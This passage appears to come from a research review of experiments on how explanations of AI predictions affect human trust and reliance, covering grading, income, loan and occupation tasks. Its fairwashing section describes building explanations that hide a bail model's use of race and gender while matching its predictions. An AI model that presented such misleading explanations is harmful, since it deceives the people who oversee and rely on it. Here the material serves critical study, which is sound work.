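Later studies show more consistently that surprise affects trust than that explanation does. In *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems on Student Trust*, Conijn, Kahr and Snijders (2023) tested a general written explanation of an essay-scoring system and a statement of its accuracy. Neither changed students' trust or motivation compared with no explanation. The grade itself had a large influence, especially how far it was from the grade students had given themselves. *Humanizing AI Grading* (2026) surveyed students who compared grading by AI with grading by a teaching assistant. Some preferred the AI because it was clearer or gave them a higher score.

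*The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 155 students on an introductory programming course. The students explained short pieces of code in plain English, and a grader built on GPT-4 marked their answers. The 81 students in the transparency group read that the grader judged overall meaning rather than keywords, that it was about as accurate as human graders, and that it was occasionally wrong. They took a short quiz on this, and each exercise showed them how accurate the grader had been on earlier answers. The other 74 knew only that an AI was grading them.

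On a scale from −2 to 2, the informed students rated the grading as more accurate (0.90 against 0.59, p = 0.03). They did not like the grader more, feel more satisfied or become more willing to have it grade their exams (0.78 against 0.84). The researchers compared nine survey questions, so a single result with this p-value could be due to chance. The students may also only have remembered reading that the grader was accurate. Orgill and colleagues point out that these students were used to automatic grading and could appeal to course staff, which may matter more to them than an explanation.

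Two other studies found that disclosure did raise trust. *The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring*, presented at a conference in April 2026, reports that trust in a language model's essay scoring was higher when the researchers disclosed the SHAP mechanism. *Towards Self-organizing Personal Knowledge Assistants in Evolving Corporate Memories* (2023) describes an online study in which 140 people imagined working with software that reorganised their files and notes. The more the software's messages explained, the more people trusted it and intended to use it, with no sign of a peak at a middle level of explanation. How much explanation they preferred varied with the situation.

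None of these studies repeats Kizilcec's comparison of three messages among disappointed and satisfied learners, so they neither confirm nor refute that pattern. Little evidence supports a general rule that trust peaks at medium transparency. There is much better evidence that people trust a grader less when it marks them below their own estimate.

### Showing detail only on request

If explanations help some users and bother others, designers can let people choose. Springer and Whittaker borrow the idea of progressive disclosure from early word processors, which hid advanced controls until someone needed them. Their meter would first show the gauge and a button for finding out how it calculated the rating. One press would bring up a sentence about positive and negative words, the next would highlight the few words that affected the rating most, and further presses would reveal the remaining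 words and details of the data and model. One of the twelve students had already tried to press the button again after seeing the colours, hoping for "bullet points to tell me why it works the way it does".

*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) tested part of this idea with a property recommendation tool. Its 32 participants received either a summary or a detailed account of the data behind the tool, all at once or in steps. Those who got the detailed account in steps wrote the best critiques, and they found the task about as demanding as people who read only a summary. Participants preferred the summaries, but the summaries did not help them evaluate the tool better. This is an early result, with about eight people per group. Critiques are still a more useful measure here than another trust score, because they show whether people could find problems.

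The system could also explain its results selectively. Kizilcec suggested explaining the procedure when a result is likely to disappoint. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) applies a similar idea to advice by showing supporting reasons only when a user's trust is low. The hypothesis is that this will reduce under-reliance without an equal rise in over-reliance, because doubtful users read reasons critically, while people who see written reasons with every answer tend to accept whatever sounds plausible.

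Both approaches leave out people who receive a wrong result that matches their expectations. A learner who overrates a weak essay and gets a generous grade is not disappointed, so the system has no cue to explain the grade and the learner has little reason to press the button.

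## Factors that seem unfamiliar or senseless

A surprising grade violates a person's expectations about the result, but the reasons can also be surprising, even when the result is what the person expected. A system might predict that someone with a master's degree earns a good salary, then highlight the person's age, 24, as a reason. The reader has to decide whether this strange reason makes the prediction less credible.

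### Income predictions with sensible and strange reasons

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, tested this with 242 American adults. The 136 in the regular group saw the age and education of eight people and judged whether each earned more or less than $50,000 a year. Next to each profile was a prediction presented as an AI's, with either age or education highlighted as the key fact. The researchers made up the predictions and highlights instead of using a real model, so that they could combine them freely.

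Before the task, participants answered questions about income. Seventy of the 136 believed, as the researchers had assumed participants would, that income rises with both age and education and that education matters more. Half the profiles described people in their mid-twenties with a master's degree, and half described people in their late forties who had only been to middle school, so age and education suggested different incomes in every profile. Someone with these beliefs would expect the young graduates to earn more than $50,000 and the older people to earn less.

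The 70 people agreed with the AI at these rates:

| The AI's prediction | Highlighted fact | Example: a 25-year-old with a master's degree | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | Education | Above $50,000 because of the degree | 90.7% |
| As expected | Age | Above $50,000 because of being 25 | 83.6% |
| The opposite | Age | Below $50,000 because of being 25 | 25.0% |
| The opposite | Education | Below $50,000 because of the degree | 22.1% |

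Chen and colleagues predicted that agreement would be highest in the top row, where both the prediction and the reason fit people's beliefs. All three comparisons with that row came out as predicted. But only the comparison between the top two rows isolates the effect of the explanation, because the prediction was different in the bottom two. A senseless reason lowered agreement from 127 to 117 of 140 judgements (seven percentage points, p = 0.017). Eight of the ten lost agreements concerned the young graduates.

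The AI also made the same prediction in the bottom two rows, though Chen and colleagues did not test the difference between them. Being 25 is a sensible reason to expect a low income, unlike having a master's degree. Yet people agreed with the AI only four more times out of 140 when it gave the sensible reason. They seem to have compared the AI's answer with their own and given little weight to the reason.

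A highlighted word may give too little information to change anyone's mind. It names a fact without indicating how the fact affects income, so readers have to work that out. Participants in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) generally understood what an explanation showed directly, but they filled the gaps with plausible assumptions that the explanation did not support. Fuller reasons can be more persuasive. In the student dropout experiment by Spillner and colleagues, people were much more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it came with a written reason. However, that experiment compared having a reason with having none, while everyone in the income experiment saw a reason.

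### Factors with no meaning at all

The other 106 participants saw the same profiles with "feature A" and "feature B" in place of labels like education and age, and values such as 0.85 and 0.13. This group agreed with 70.6% of the AI's predictions, compared with 54.3% in the regular group. This confirmed the remaining hypothesis, that people follow the AI more when they have no intuition to judge it by.

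The size of that gap depends on the mix of predictions. Half of them went against common sense, and people who could read the labels rejected most of those. On the sensible half, the 70 people with the assumed beliefs agreed 87% of the time, well above the anonymised group's overall rate. Meaningless labels don't always make people agree more, but they remove the information people need to justify rejecting a prediction.

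Chen and colleagues also prove that explanations cannot help such people find errors. A feature attribution comes from the model alone, so if the model has already made the best prediction it can from the case, the attribution adds no information about the right answer. They imagine an alien who knows no human language and sees that the word "basketball" led a model to file an article under sports. The alien learns something about the model but cannot judge whether basketball has anything to do with sports, so its best policy is to accept every prediction, whether or not it sees the explanation.

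To catch an error, a person therefore has to contribute knowledge that the model lacks. They may know that a factor is irrelevant or that it works in the other direction. The display can prompt them to use this knowledge, but the outcome depends on whether the knowledge is correct. The income experiment illustrates this argument but does not test the proof directly. It also measured only agreement, so it does not show whether people were right to agree.

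### Nonsense that lowers trust and nonsense that doesn't

Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results on whether senseless explanations lower trust. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) asked people to sort 15 tweets into offensive and inoffensive, first alone and then with a classifier's answer shown. Depending on the group, the classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, and participants saw no explanation, four highlighted words that had influenced the classifier, or four words picked at random. The nine groups gave 286 valid responses in total.

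Highlighting words lowered average trust in the classifier with 97% accuracy from 3.0 to 2.7 on a questionnaire, whether the words were faithful or random. With the 76% classifier, only random words lowered trust, from 2.6 to 2.2. Trust in the 3% classifier was low with or without highlighting. The researchers suggest that people expect a classifier to reason as they do and are disappointed when the highlighted words don't match their own reasoning. This could happen even with faithful words, because the 97% classifier relied on statistical patterns that may mean little to a reader.

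The participants who reported less trust were, if anything, easier to mislead. With the 97% classifier, each person had only one chance to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. People did so at a rate of 0.36 with faithful highlighting, 0.17 with random words highlighted and 0.06 with no highlighting. If the groups were equal in size, that is about eleven, five and two people. Papenmeier and colleagues call this measure ambiguous and highly variable.

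*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found a similar loss of confidence with pictures. Sixty students reviewed 40 photos that a simulated system had labelled as cats or dogs, with either 95% or 70% of the labels correct. One version highlighted ears, eyes and snouts, another highlighted background and nondescript fur, and a third highlighted nothing. The students then predicted whether the system would label 50 new photos correctly. Those who had seen the meaningless highlights expected more errors than the others, although all three versions were equally accurate. Students who had seen meaningful highlights did not expect fewer errors than those who had seen no highlights.

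Nourani and colleagues describe this as underestimating the system's accuracy. The students' low estimates may be more reasonable than that suggests, because they were predicting performance on new photos. A system that recognises dogs by the grass behind them could do well on 40 pictures and fail on the next 50.

*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) reports the contrary result from a trial in which 1,058 people guessed ages from photographs of faces. Most saw a model's prediction, and some also saw a saliency map, which colours the parts of a picture that mattered to a model. The predictions always came from the same good model, but only some of the maps did. Those maps concentrated on eyes and wrinkles. The others came from a model that had learned to use the background, or were random blotches near the edge of the photo.

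| What people saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photo only | 10.0 |
| Photo and prediction | 8.4 |
| The same, with the good model's map | 8.0 |
| The same, with the background model's map | 8.5 |
| The same, with a random map | 8.7 |

The prediction helped, but none of the maps significantly changed accuracy or how closely people followed the prediction. Participants even rated the random maps 4.7 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, compared with 5.4 for the good model's maps.

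### Why people ignored the faulty maps

Part of the answer may be that some nonsense is easier to recognise. Most readers know which words make a tweet offensive, and a box around a tree plainly does not show a cat, but fewer people know what a good saliency map of a face looks like. This can't be the whole explanation, because some participants in the age study did notice the fault. One said the model "did a poor job recognizing face or features" but went along with it because the ages sounded mostly correct. Another described the highlighted areas as "totally out of whack, like on the wall".

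These people also had more reason to keep relying on the system. People who guessed ages without help were wrong by ten years on average, whereas anyone can tell a cat from a dog and loses nothing by doubting a system that does it. The age predictions came from a good model that was more accurate than people guessing alone, so the participants who disregarded the random maps were right to do so, whatever their reasons.

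The studies also measured trust differently. Chu and colleagues defined it as how close guesses were to the prediction, which is more like reliance, while the loss of trust in the tweet study appeared in a questionnaire. The non-significant result for the random maps does not rule out an effect, because the confidence interval allowed for guesses up to 1.5 years further from the prediction, a sizeable drop in reliance. Saliency maps may also be a weak form of explanation. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with them, found that other types usually did better.

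A more recent experiment suggests another reason why people miss this kind of fault. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, showed 59 people pictures of trespassers near railway tracks, each with a simulated AI's verdict on whether the situation was dangerous. The explanation consisted of five other pictures that the AI supposedly treated as similar. If all five shared a feature with the original, this implied that the AI had used it. Participants rated how well the AI had done its job, from 0 to 100.

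Participants gave higher ratings when the pictures matched the original in details relevant to danger, such as the person's distance from the tracks (60.1 against 48.5). Matching backgrounds should have lowered the ratings, since an AI that relies on scenery may fail in other places, and an instruction video had warned participants about explanations that were too similar to the original. Yet the average rating was 55.0 with matching backgrounds and 53.6 with varied ones, and only five of the 59 participants clearly preferred the varied ones. When the pictures showed the wrong distance, participants even gave the AI credit for matching the background.

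Müller and Klausing suspect that people replace a hard question with an easier one. They ask whether the background matters for danger, decide that it doesn't, and ignore it, when they should ask whether the AI is using something that doesn't matter. The participants were novices judging a simulated system, but the backgrounds repeated exactly, which made the fault far easier to spot than it would be in practice.

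### Reasons that resemble one's own

People may also give familiar reasons too much credit. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites an argument that trust grows when a system's reasoning appears to match clinical understanding. It compares this to face validity, which a test has when it seems to measure the right thing.

When people choose an advisor, shared reasoning can matter more to them than a shared conclusion. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisors responding to eight everyday dilemmas. One type of advisor argued from the person's own values but reached the opposite conclusion to the one those values favoured. For example, it might advise someone who puts family first to accept a promotion that would leave less time for the children, because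 the money would help care for them. This type received 40% of the choices, eight percentage points more than advisors that matched both the values and the conclusion, and ten points more than those that matched only the conclusion.

In the income experiment, the conclusion mattered much more than the reason, possibly because the task was different. People judging an income have an answer to check, while people with a dilemma may want a new perspective from someone who cares about the same things. The researchers inferred the favoured option from a questionnaire, so some participants may not have favoured it. When Park and colleagues asked about using the advisors for new tasks, the preference for shared reasons alone weakened. Because the dilemmas had no right answers, the study cannot show whether shared reasons led people to better advice.

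Another experiment did have right answers. The 2026 study *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* started from the hope that written reasons would let people check the logic of advice instead of comparing it with their intuitions. Reasons raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. But they did not help people spot wrong advice, which participants overrode 40.0% of the time without reasons and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

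People also don't always dismiss advice that clashes with their strong beliefs. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), 377 Americans stated how likely an answer was before and after seeing an AI's recommendation, which came without reasons. People who had been nearly certain moved further towards the recommendation when it contradicted them, though they also had more room to move. Someone who goes from 5% to 30% has changed their mind a lot but would still answer no, so a yes/no measure like the one in the income experiment would miss the change.

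### What an odd factor can tell the reader

An odd factor may be a spurious correlation, which holds in the training data by accident and will fail elsewhere. It may also be a real signal that the reader has never heard of. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *The impact of explainable artificial intelligence on users information processing*, point out that showing people a model's factors can teach them relationships they did not know about. Both kinds of factor look equally strange to the reader. A familiar factor can also mislead, since a model can give it the wrong weight.

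An odd factor is still some evidence of error, but it may not justify rejecting the prediction. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 yes/no cases, and an odd factor appears in 30% of its wrong predictions and 20% of its right ones. Odd factors will then appear in 6 wrong predictions and 16 right ones. Overriding all 22 would correct 6 errors and create 16 new ones, leaving 70 correct decisions instead of 80. With this system, rejecting every oddly explained prediction improves accuracy only if odd factors are more than four times as common among wrong predictions as among right ones. Below that ratio, an odd factor is at most a reason to look at the prediction more closely.

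Chen and colleagues discuss a model for detecting fake hotel reviews that treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of fakery. Most people would see nothing suspicious in a review of a Chicago hotel that names the city. The word could reflect how the researchers collected the data, since the fake reviews came from paid writers asked to review Chicago hotels. It could also reflect something general about how people make up a visit, since they are less likely to mention details such as the street or neighbourhood. Even on a close look, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

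Testing on more reviews from the same collection would not settle the matter, because they would contain the same accidental pattern. The age study shows how misleading such a test can be. To create their background model, Chu and colleagues altered the brightness of the photos' backgrounds according to each person's age. On test photos altered in the same way, this faulty model appeared more accurate than the good one, with an average error of 4.6 years compared with the good model's 5.2 years on ordinary photos.

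Deleting "Chicago" from the reviews and running the model again would show how much the model depends on the word, but not whether it should. A better test would use genuine and fake reviews of hotels in other cities, written by other people under different instructions. If people who invent a stay tend to name the city and leave out the neighbourhood, a model trained on Boston reviews should treat "Boston" as a sign of a fake review. If it doesn't, the link between "Chicago" and fake reviews was probably a coincidence in the original data.

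Someone checking one review at a time cannot run these tests, but the developers can. Chen and colleagues suggest adding a track record to the display, such as a note that the model is right 90% of the time when "Chicago" is an important factor. That figure is illustrative, and a real one would hold only for reviews like those in the test. But it would show the reader how often the model is wrong in such cases, which the highlighted word alone does not.

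## Loan decisions: charts that reveal the use of an applicant's sex

Someone reading a hotel review can't easily tell whether "Chicago" is a legitimate clue, but most people object to a lender using an applicant's sex, even if it correlates with repayment. Sex is a sensitive attribute, a personal characteristic that people widely consider unfair to use in a decision. If a chart reveals that a model uses it, readers who understand the chart can see a problem without further tests.

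Kaufman and colleagues tested how well people understand such charts and how that understanding affects their trust. They recruited 818 people online, about three quarters of whom were beginners in machine learning or knew nothing about it.

### A biased model and six charts

The researchers trained a model on census records to recommend granting or refusing loans based on age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and sex. In the records, 31% of men but only 11% of women qualified for a loan. The model made this gap much wider, approving 24% of men and 1.4% of women in test cases, so a man was about 17 times as likely as a woman to get a loan.

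Each participant worked through seven scenarios. Three involved men, three involved women, and one compared a man and a woman who were the same in every factor except sex. The model approved one and refused the other.

The first part of the study had 438 participants, and each saw only one of six kinds of chart. Kaufman and colleagues gave all the charts the same ranking of factors and the same contributions, so that differences in the answers would come from the design. Participants answered the comprehension and trust questions described at the start of this reference. They also answered four questions about perceived bias, which asked whether the model included potentially discriminating factors, used every factor it should, avoided unnecessary ones and was fair.

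The scores below are totals across all scenarios. Each column has its own scale, so a comprehension score can't be compared with a trust score.

| Chart | What the reader sees | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Bars pointing towards yes or no for each factor, with the probability of each outcome | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | Arrows that lead step by step from the base value to the prediction | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
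| SHAP force | The same shares, laid end to end in a single bar | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | A coloured table of each factor's contribution | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus (CP) profiles | One graph per factor, showing how the prediction would change if only that factor changed | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | A rule listing the facts that are enough to fix the decision, with examples | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

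The first four charts explicitly show how much each factor counted and in which direction. Their average comprehension score was 39.0, compared with 23.5 for the last two, where readers have to work this out themselves. For example, to find the most important factor in a set of CP profiles, readers have to compare how far the line moves on each of five graphs.

The questions suited some charts better than others. CP profiles are good at showing what would happen if an applicant were ten years older, but none of the questions covered that. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that these graphs were not meant to rank the factors. The low score means that readers struggled to get these particular answers from the graphs, though they may have learned other things.

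A chart's layout may affect trust even when the information is the same. The two SHAP charts show identical shares, and people understood them about equally well, but trust was six points lower with the single bar than with the waterfall. That is about half the difference between the most and least trusted charts. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that the horizontal bar itself may have reduced trust, but they did not test this separately.

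People were also poor judges of their own understanding. The correlation between how well they thought they understood the model and their scores on the questions was only 0.33. A designer who asks users whether a chart is clear will therefore learn little about whether they understand it.

### Why better understanding went with less trust

Participants who understood the model better tended to trust it less. The correlation was −0.28, so comprehension accounted for about 8% of the differences in trust.

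Kaufman and colleagues explain this with a mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing is linked to another through a step in between, here proposed to be noticing bias. If understanding lowers trust only by helping people notice bias, then among people who perceive the same amount of bias, those who understand more should trust the model no less than those who understand less.

The researchers found that each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 0.63 points of trust for each extra point of comprehension. With perceived bias held constant, the remaining link between comprehension and trust was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

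The result fits the explanation but does not prove it. The researchers measured perceived bias but could not assign it to participants, so disliking a model may also make people more likely to call it unfair. The questions also overlap, since someone who disagrees that "This model is fair" will probably hesitate to trust it with other people's loans. People who are good at reading charts may also be more sceptical of computer models in general.

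### Three follow-up experiments

To test for cause and effect, Kaufman and colleagues ran three experiments, each comparing two groups who saw the same seven scenarios.

In the first, both groups saw CP profiles, but one group could also move the mouse over a graph to see the factor's exact contribution. In the second, both groups saw a new chart that combined the most helpful features of the others. One group's chart explained the biased model, and the other's explained a model that the researchers had trained to approve men and women at similar rates, and older and younger people at similar rates.

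In the third experiment, everyone saw the biased model and only the chart's design differed. One version of the combined chart was as simple as possible, with no numbers on the axes. The other added CP profiles, because people who saw those graphs in the first part had perceived the least bias. The profiles appeared when people moved the mouse over a factor.

This table gives the effects in standard deviations:

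| What the researchers changed | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added exact values to the CP profiles | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replaced the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Used the design meant to make bias less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

All the changes went in the direction the researchers had predicted. Exact values helped people understand the biased model, and they trusted it less. People trusted the fairer model more. In the third experiment, trust rose although the model was just as biased and people understood it almost equally well.

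The evidence for the smaller effects is weaker than the reported p-values suggest. Each group had about 75 people, and with groups of that size, chance alone produces a difference of 0.2 standard deviations or more about one time in five. Yet Kaufman and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for differences of 0.20 to 0.27. They could have gotten such values by counting each person's answers to the seven scenarios as separate observations, which would overstate the certainty because one person's answers tend to be similar. The effects of exact values on comprehension and of the fairer model on trust are large enough to be credible even if they did this, but the effect of design alone on trust is small enough that it needs support from other studies.

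### Winning back trust without changing the model

People had good reason to lose trust in the biased model when a chart made clear that the model treated two people differently although they differed only in sex. A bank that chose among the six charts by their average trust scores would pick the CP profiles, whose readers perceived the least bias.

The biased model deserved distrust because it was unfair, but it was slightly more accurate than the fairer one, with 81.4% of cases right compared with 79.0%. The trust score combines questions about accuracy with questions about willingness to rely on the model, so it can't show whether people distinguished between the two.

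An older experiment gives stronger evidence that presentation can win trust for an unfair model. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model that predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. Its rules used race and gender, and all the law students they surveyed thought it should use neither. The researchers then wrote other sets of rules that imitated the model's predictions and presented these as explanations of the model.

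Forty-one law students each saw either the model's real rules or one of three explanations, then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The real rules, with race and gender | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender and criminal history | 10% |
| An explanation without race, gender or the criminal history that students wanted included | 70% |
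| An explanation without race or gender, but with that criminal history | 88% |

The criminal history consisted of earlier jail terms and missed court dates, which the real model did not use. Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are imprecise, but the gap between 9% and 88% is far too large to be due to chance.

The misleading explanations passed a common technical check, since all three matched the model's predictions in at least 97% of cases. This is possible because other facts about a defendant can indirectly reveal race or gender. For example, if a permitted factor and a forbidden one always have the same value, an explanation based only on the permitted factor will match every prediction of a model that uses only the forbidden one, even though the explanation misstates which factor the model uses.

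Fairwashing is explaining an unfair model in a way that makes it look fair. The bail explanations did this by leaving out race and gender. Kaufman's charts still showed the applicant's sex, and the version that people trusted more contained additional accurate information. A designer could therefore accidentally make bias less noticeable by adding more to look at. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), irrelevant charts were also associated with higher trust in an unfair model.

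### Whether understanding raises trust in a fair model

If people distrusted the loan model because they saw its bias, a clearer chart of a fair model might raise trust. Kaufman and colleagues did not test this. They compared a fair and an unfair model using the same kind of chart, but did not compare a clear and an unclear chart of the fair model.

The second experiment also leaves some doubt about why people preferred the fairer model. In the first part of the study, people trusted the model much more when they expected it to give them a loan, or when they expected a refusal but agreed with it. The fairer model could make different recommendations, so participants may have trusted it partly because they liked its decisions.

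Some participants called even the fairer model discriminatory just because sex and age appeared among its factors. The 19 non-binary participants across all the surveys judged whichever model they saw to be discriminatory. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that data with only two genders may have made them feel excluded. The model openly used sex as a factor, and bias against women is a familiar problem, so people may have been looking for it from the start. A less familiar form of bias would probably be harder to spot.

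In other studies, including several cited in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), understanding and trust rose together. The most recent is *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), in which 128 participants rated seven explanatory charts, including SHAP and LIME, once on their own and once with a text written by a language model. The text raised participants' ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust in the prediction by 0.26. A mediation analysis linked almost all of the rise in trust to the rise in perceived understanding.

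This need not contradict the loan study, because Truss and colleagues did not choose their models for being biased. Understanding a model may raise trust unless it reveals something objectionable, in which case it may lower trust. But their participants only rated their own understanding, and Kaufman found such ratings to be a poor guide to actual understanding. The language model was also instructed to mention improvements in accuracy where possible. For example, participants read that the displays of a system for finding faulty circuit boards had helped inspectors detect 93% of defects instead of 82%. Reading that might increase their trust whether or not they understood the chart.

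### Choosing between fairness and profit

Kaufman's participants only gave opinions about the model, but an earlier study by some of the same researchers asked people to choose between models. In the main experiment of *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023), 1,326 people played 48 rounds of an investment game. In each round, they saw what two models had earned for men and for women, then chose one to invest with.

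The fair model gave both genders the same return, while the biased model gave one gender a higher return but had a higher average. For example, the fair model might return 50% to everyone, and the biased one 40% to men and 80% to women, an average of 60%. Some people invested for themselves, and others invested for a client whose gender they did not know.

This table shows how often men and women chose the fair model:

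| The biased model paid more to | Men, for themselves | Women, for themselves | Men, for a client | Women, for a client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's own gender | 17.3% | 26.1% | 35.0% | 41.6% |
| The other gender | 49.6% | 68.5% | 41.7% | 58.4% |

When investing for themselves, both men and women were more than twice as likely to choose the fair model if the biased one put them at a disadvantage. This pattern was weaker when they invested for someone else. Women chose the fair model more often than men did in every case.

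Many people seem to weigh fairness against what it costs, so those who picked the biased model may still have cared about fairness. In a second experiment, one of the biased models paid 55% to one gender and 65% to the other, while the fair model paid everyone 50%. About a quarter of the choices went to the fair model, even though everybody earned less under it. When the biased model paid 35% to one gender and 85% to the other, the fair model's share rose to 58%.

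Presentation had a less consistent effect. In the main experiment, people chose the fair model in 49.8% of rounds when they read the returns as text and in 34.8% when they saw bar charts. In the second experiment, they chose it slightly more often with bar charts (42.7%) than with text (41.0%). Gaba and colleagues point out that the second experiment covered only a few levels of bias, so the two are hard to compare. Even so, the results give designers little reason to expect that text will generally lead to fairer choices.

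A written warning had a clearer effect. In a third experiment, with 209 people, the fair model received 38.0% of choices when neither model carried a warning and 54.2% when a label described the biased model as unfair to a specific gender. But when the researchers put the same label on the fair model, its share fell to 25.4%, although the chart beside the label showed that it paid men and women equally. Many participants believed the label over the figures, so a wrong warning can lead people to reject a fair model.

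The game measures people's choices, which are closer to reliance than questionnaire answers are. But the investments were imaginary, and participants received the same pay whatever they chose. They also compared two models side by side, whereas a loan officer usually has one system and must decide whether to follow its advice on a particular applicant.

### Noticing bias and still following it

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) studies a situation closer to the loan officer's. Its 350 participants saw a biased model's predictions while judging whether loan applicants would repay on time. US law bars lenders from considering gender, so the researchers had to add invented genders to real loan records. They arranged the data so that men repaid on time more often. Among the applicants each participant saw, the model predicted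 on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women.

Some participants also saw a bar chart of how each factor had influenced the model's prediction. When gender was among the factors, they were more likely to notice that the model was unfair. Yet their own predictions moved towards the model's bias. They predicted on-time repayment for fewer women than people who saw no chart did, while their predictions for men did not change significantly.

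Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations helped people rationalise the model's predictions. Some participants wrote that they had tried to ignore gender, and those who mentioned it when judging women tended to be favourable or neutral. Others accepted the bias, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

The chart made people's predictions more accurate, which is the usual measure of success, so anyone who measured only accuracy would have recommended it. Accuracy rose because the researchers had built the data so that women repaid late more often, and people who followed the model's bias were therefore right more often.

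Other participants saw a version in which the model used the applicant's university instead of gender. Some of the universities were women's colleges, which made university a proxy, a factor that is not itself sensitive but is correlated with one that is. The chart again led people to approve fewer women, but this time it did not help them notice the unfairness. Some participants followed the model in counting a women's college against an applicant, writing that the applicant "didn't go to a good college".

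Halfway through the task, the researchers told participants that the model had favoured men, and told some of them which universities were linked to women. Among people who had the chart and the university version, this information increased the share of women they approved relative to men. People who received all of the information also rated the model as less fair. But their decisions were not detectably fairer than those of people who had neither the chart nor the information, so the disclosure mostly just undid the harm the chart had caused.

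## Professor or teacher: highlighting gendered words

In the loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues, the chart helped people notice that the model used gender, yet their decisions moved towards its bias. By contrast, when Schoeffer and colleagues highlighted gendered words in short biographies, people rejected more of the AI's advice, and the gap between errors about women and errors about men shrank. But they did not get better at telling which advice was wrong.

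### The same advice with different reasons

The 600 participants read biographies of 14 people and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Recruiters who search the web for candidates need to know people's occupations, and people whose occupation they get wrong may never hear about suitable jobs. The biographies came from a large collection of web pages, in which 45% of the professors and 60% of the teachers were women.

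Schoeffer and colleagues trained two models that had no words in common. One used 543 words that appear more often in biographies of professors or teachers than in those of people in other occupations, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". The other used the 214 words that best predicted a person's gender. These included pronouns, "husband" and "wife", but also "dance", "art" and "engineering", which readers may not think of as gendered. Both models were weighted sums, so the highlighting could accurately show which words each one used.

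A third of the participants saw the relevant words highlighted, a third saw the gendered words highlighted, and a third saw no highlighting. Everyone got the same advice, because the researchers chose biographies on which the two models agreed. They also excluded biographies that either model classified with more than 80% confidence, which removed many of the easy cases. Participants earned a bonus of £0.05 for each correct answer.

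The 14 biographies broke down like this:

| Person | Advice: teacher | Advice: professor |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, teacher | 3 (right) | 0 |
| Woman, professor | 3 (wrong) | 1 (right) |
| Man, teacher | 1 (right) | 3 (wrong) |
| Man, professor | 0 | 3 (right) |

All six errors fit the stereotype that professors are men and teachers are women. The advice was right in 8 of 14 cases, so someone who always followed it would score 57%.

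### More overrides, but no better judgement

People were right 59.5% of the time with no highlighting, 56.9% with relevant words highlighted and 58.0% with gendered words highlighted. These differences are well within chance (p = 0.26).

The error rates that Schoeffer and colleagues report average 59.5% only if the two biographies where the advice went against the stereotype are left out. On the other 12, always following the advice would score 50%, so people contributed more of their own judgement than a comparison with 57% suggests. The same error rates imply that people without highlighting overrode 50% of the wrong advice and 31% of the right advice, a difference of 19 percentage points. Based on the accuracy figures, the difference was about 14 points when relevant words were highlighted and 16 when gendered words were highlighted, so neither kind of highlighting made people more selective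 about which advice they overrode.

The highlighting changed how often people overrode the advice. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's summary published by the University of Texas, reports an override rate 4.5 percentage points higher with gendered words highlighted than with relevant ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.005). The evidence for a difference compared with no highlighting is weaker. *On the Interplay of Transparency and Fairness in AI-Informed Decision-Making*, Schöffer's 2023 doctoral thesis, which includes the same experiment, gives p-values of 0.082 for gendered words and 0.307 for relevant ones. People who saw gendered words highlighted overrode clearly more of the right advice than people who saw no highlighting (p = 0.012), but not detectably more of the wrong advice (p = 0.485).

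On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the fairness of the AI's procedures at 3.53 when they saw relevant words highlighted and 2.54 when they saw gendered ones. Those who gave the lowest ratings had overridden 52% of the AI's advice, compared with 31% among those who gave the highest. People who gave lower ratings had overridden more of both the right and the wrong advice. Participants gave their ratings after the task, so some may have called the AI unfair partly because they had just rejected so much of its advice.

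People could not use the gendered words to decide which advice to reject, because those words influenced all of it. "She" may count towards "teacher" as much in a female professor's biography as in a female schoolteacher's. A reader who objects to the word therefore has as much reason to reject the correct advice about the schoolteacher as the wrong advice about the professor.

### How the errors moved between women and men

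Error-rate disparity is the difference between how often people make a particular error about women and how often they make it about men. For professors whom people take for teachers, the formula is:

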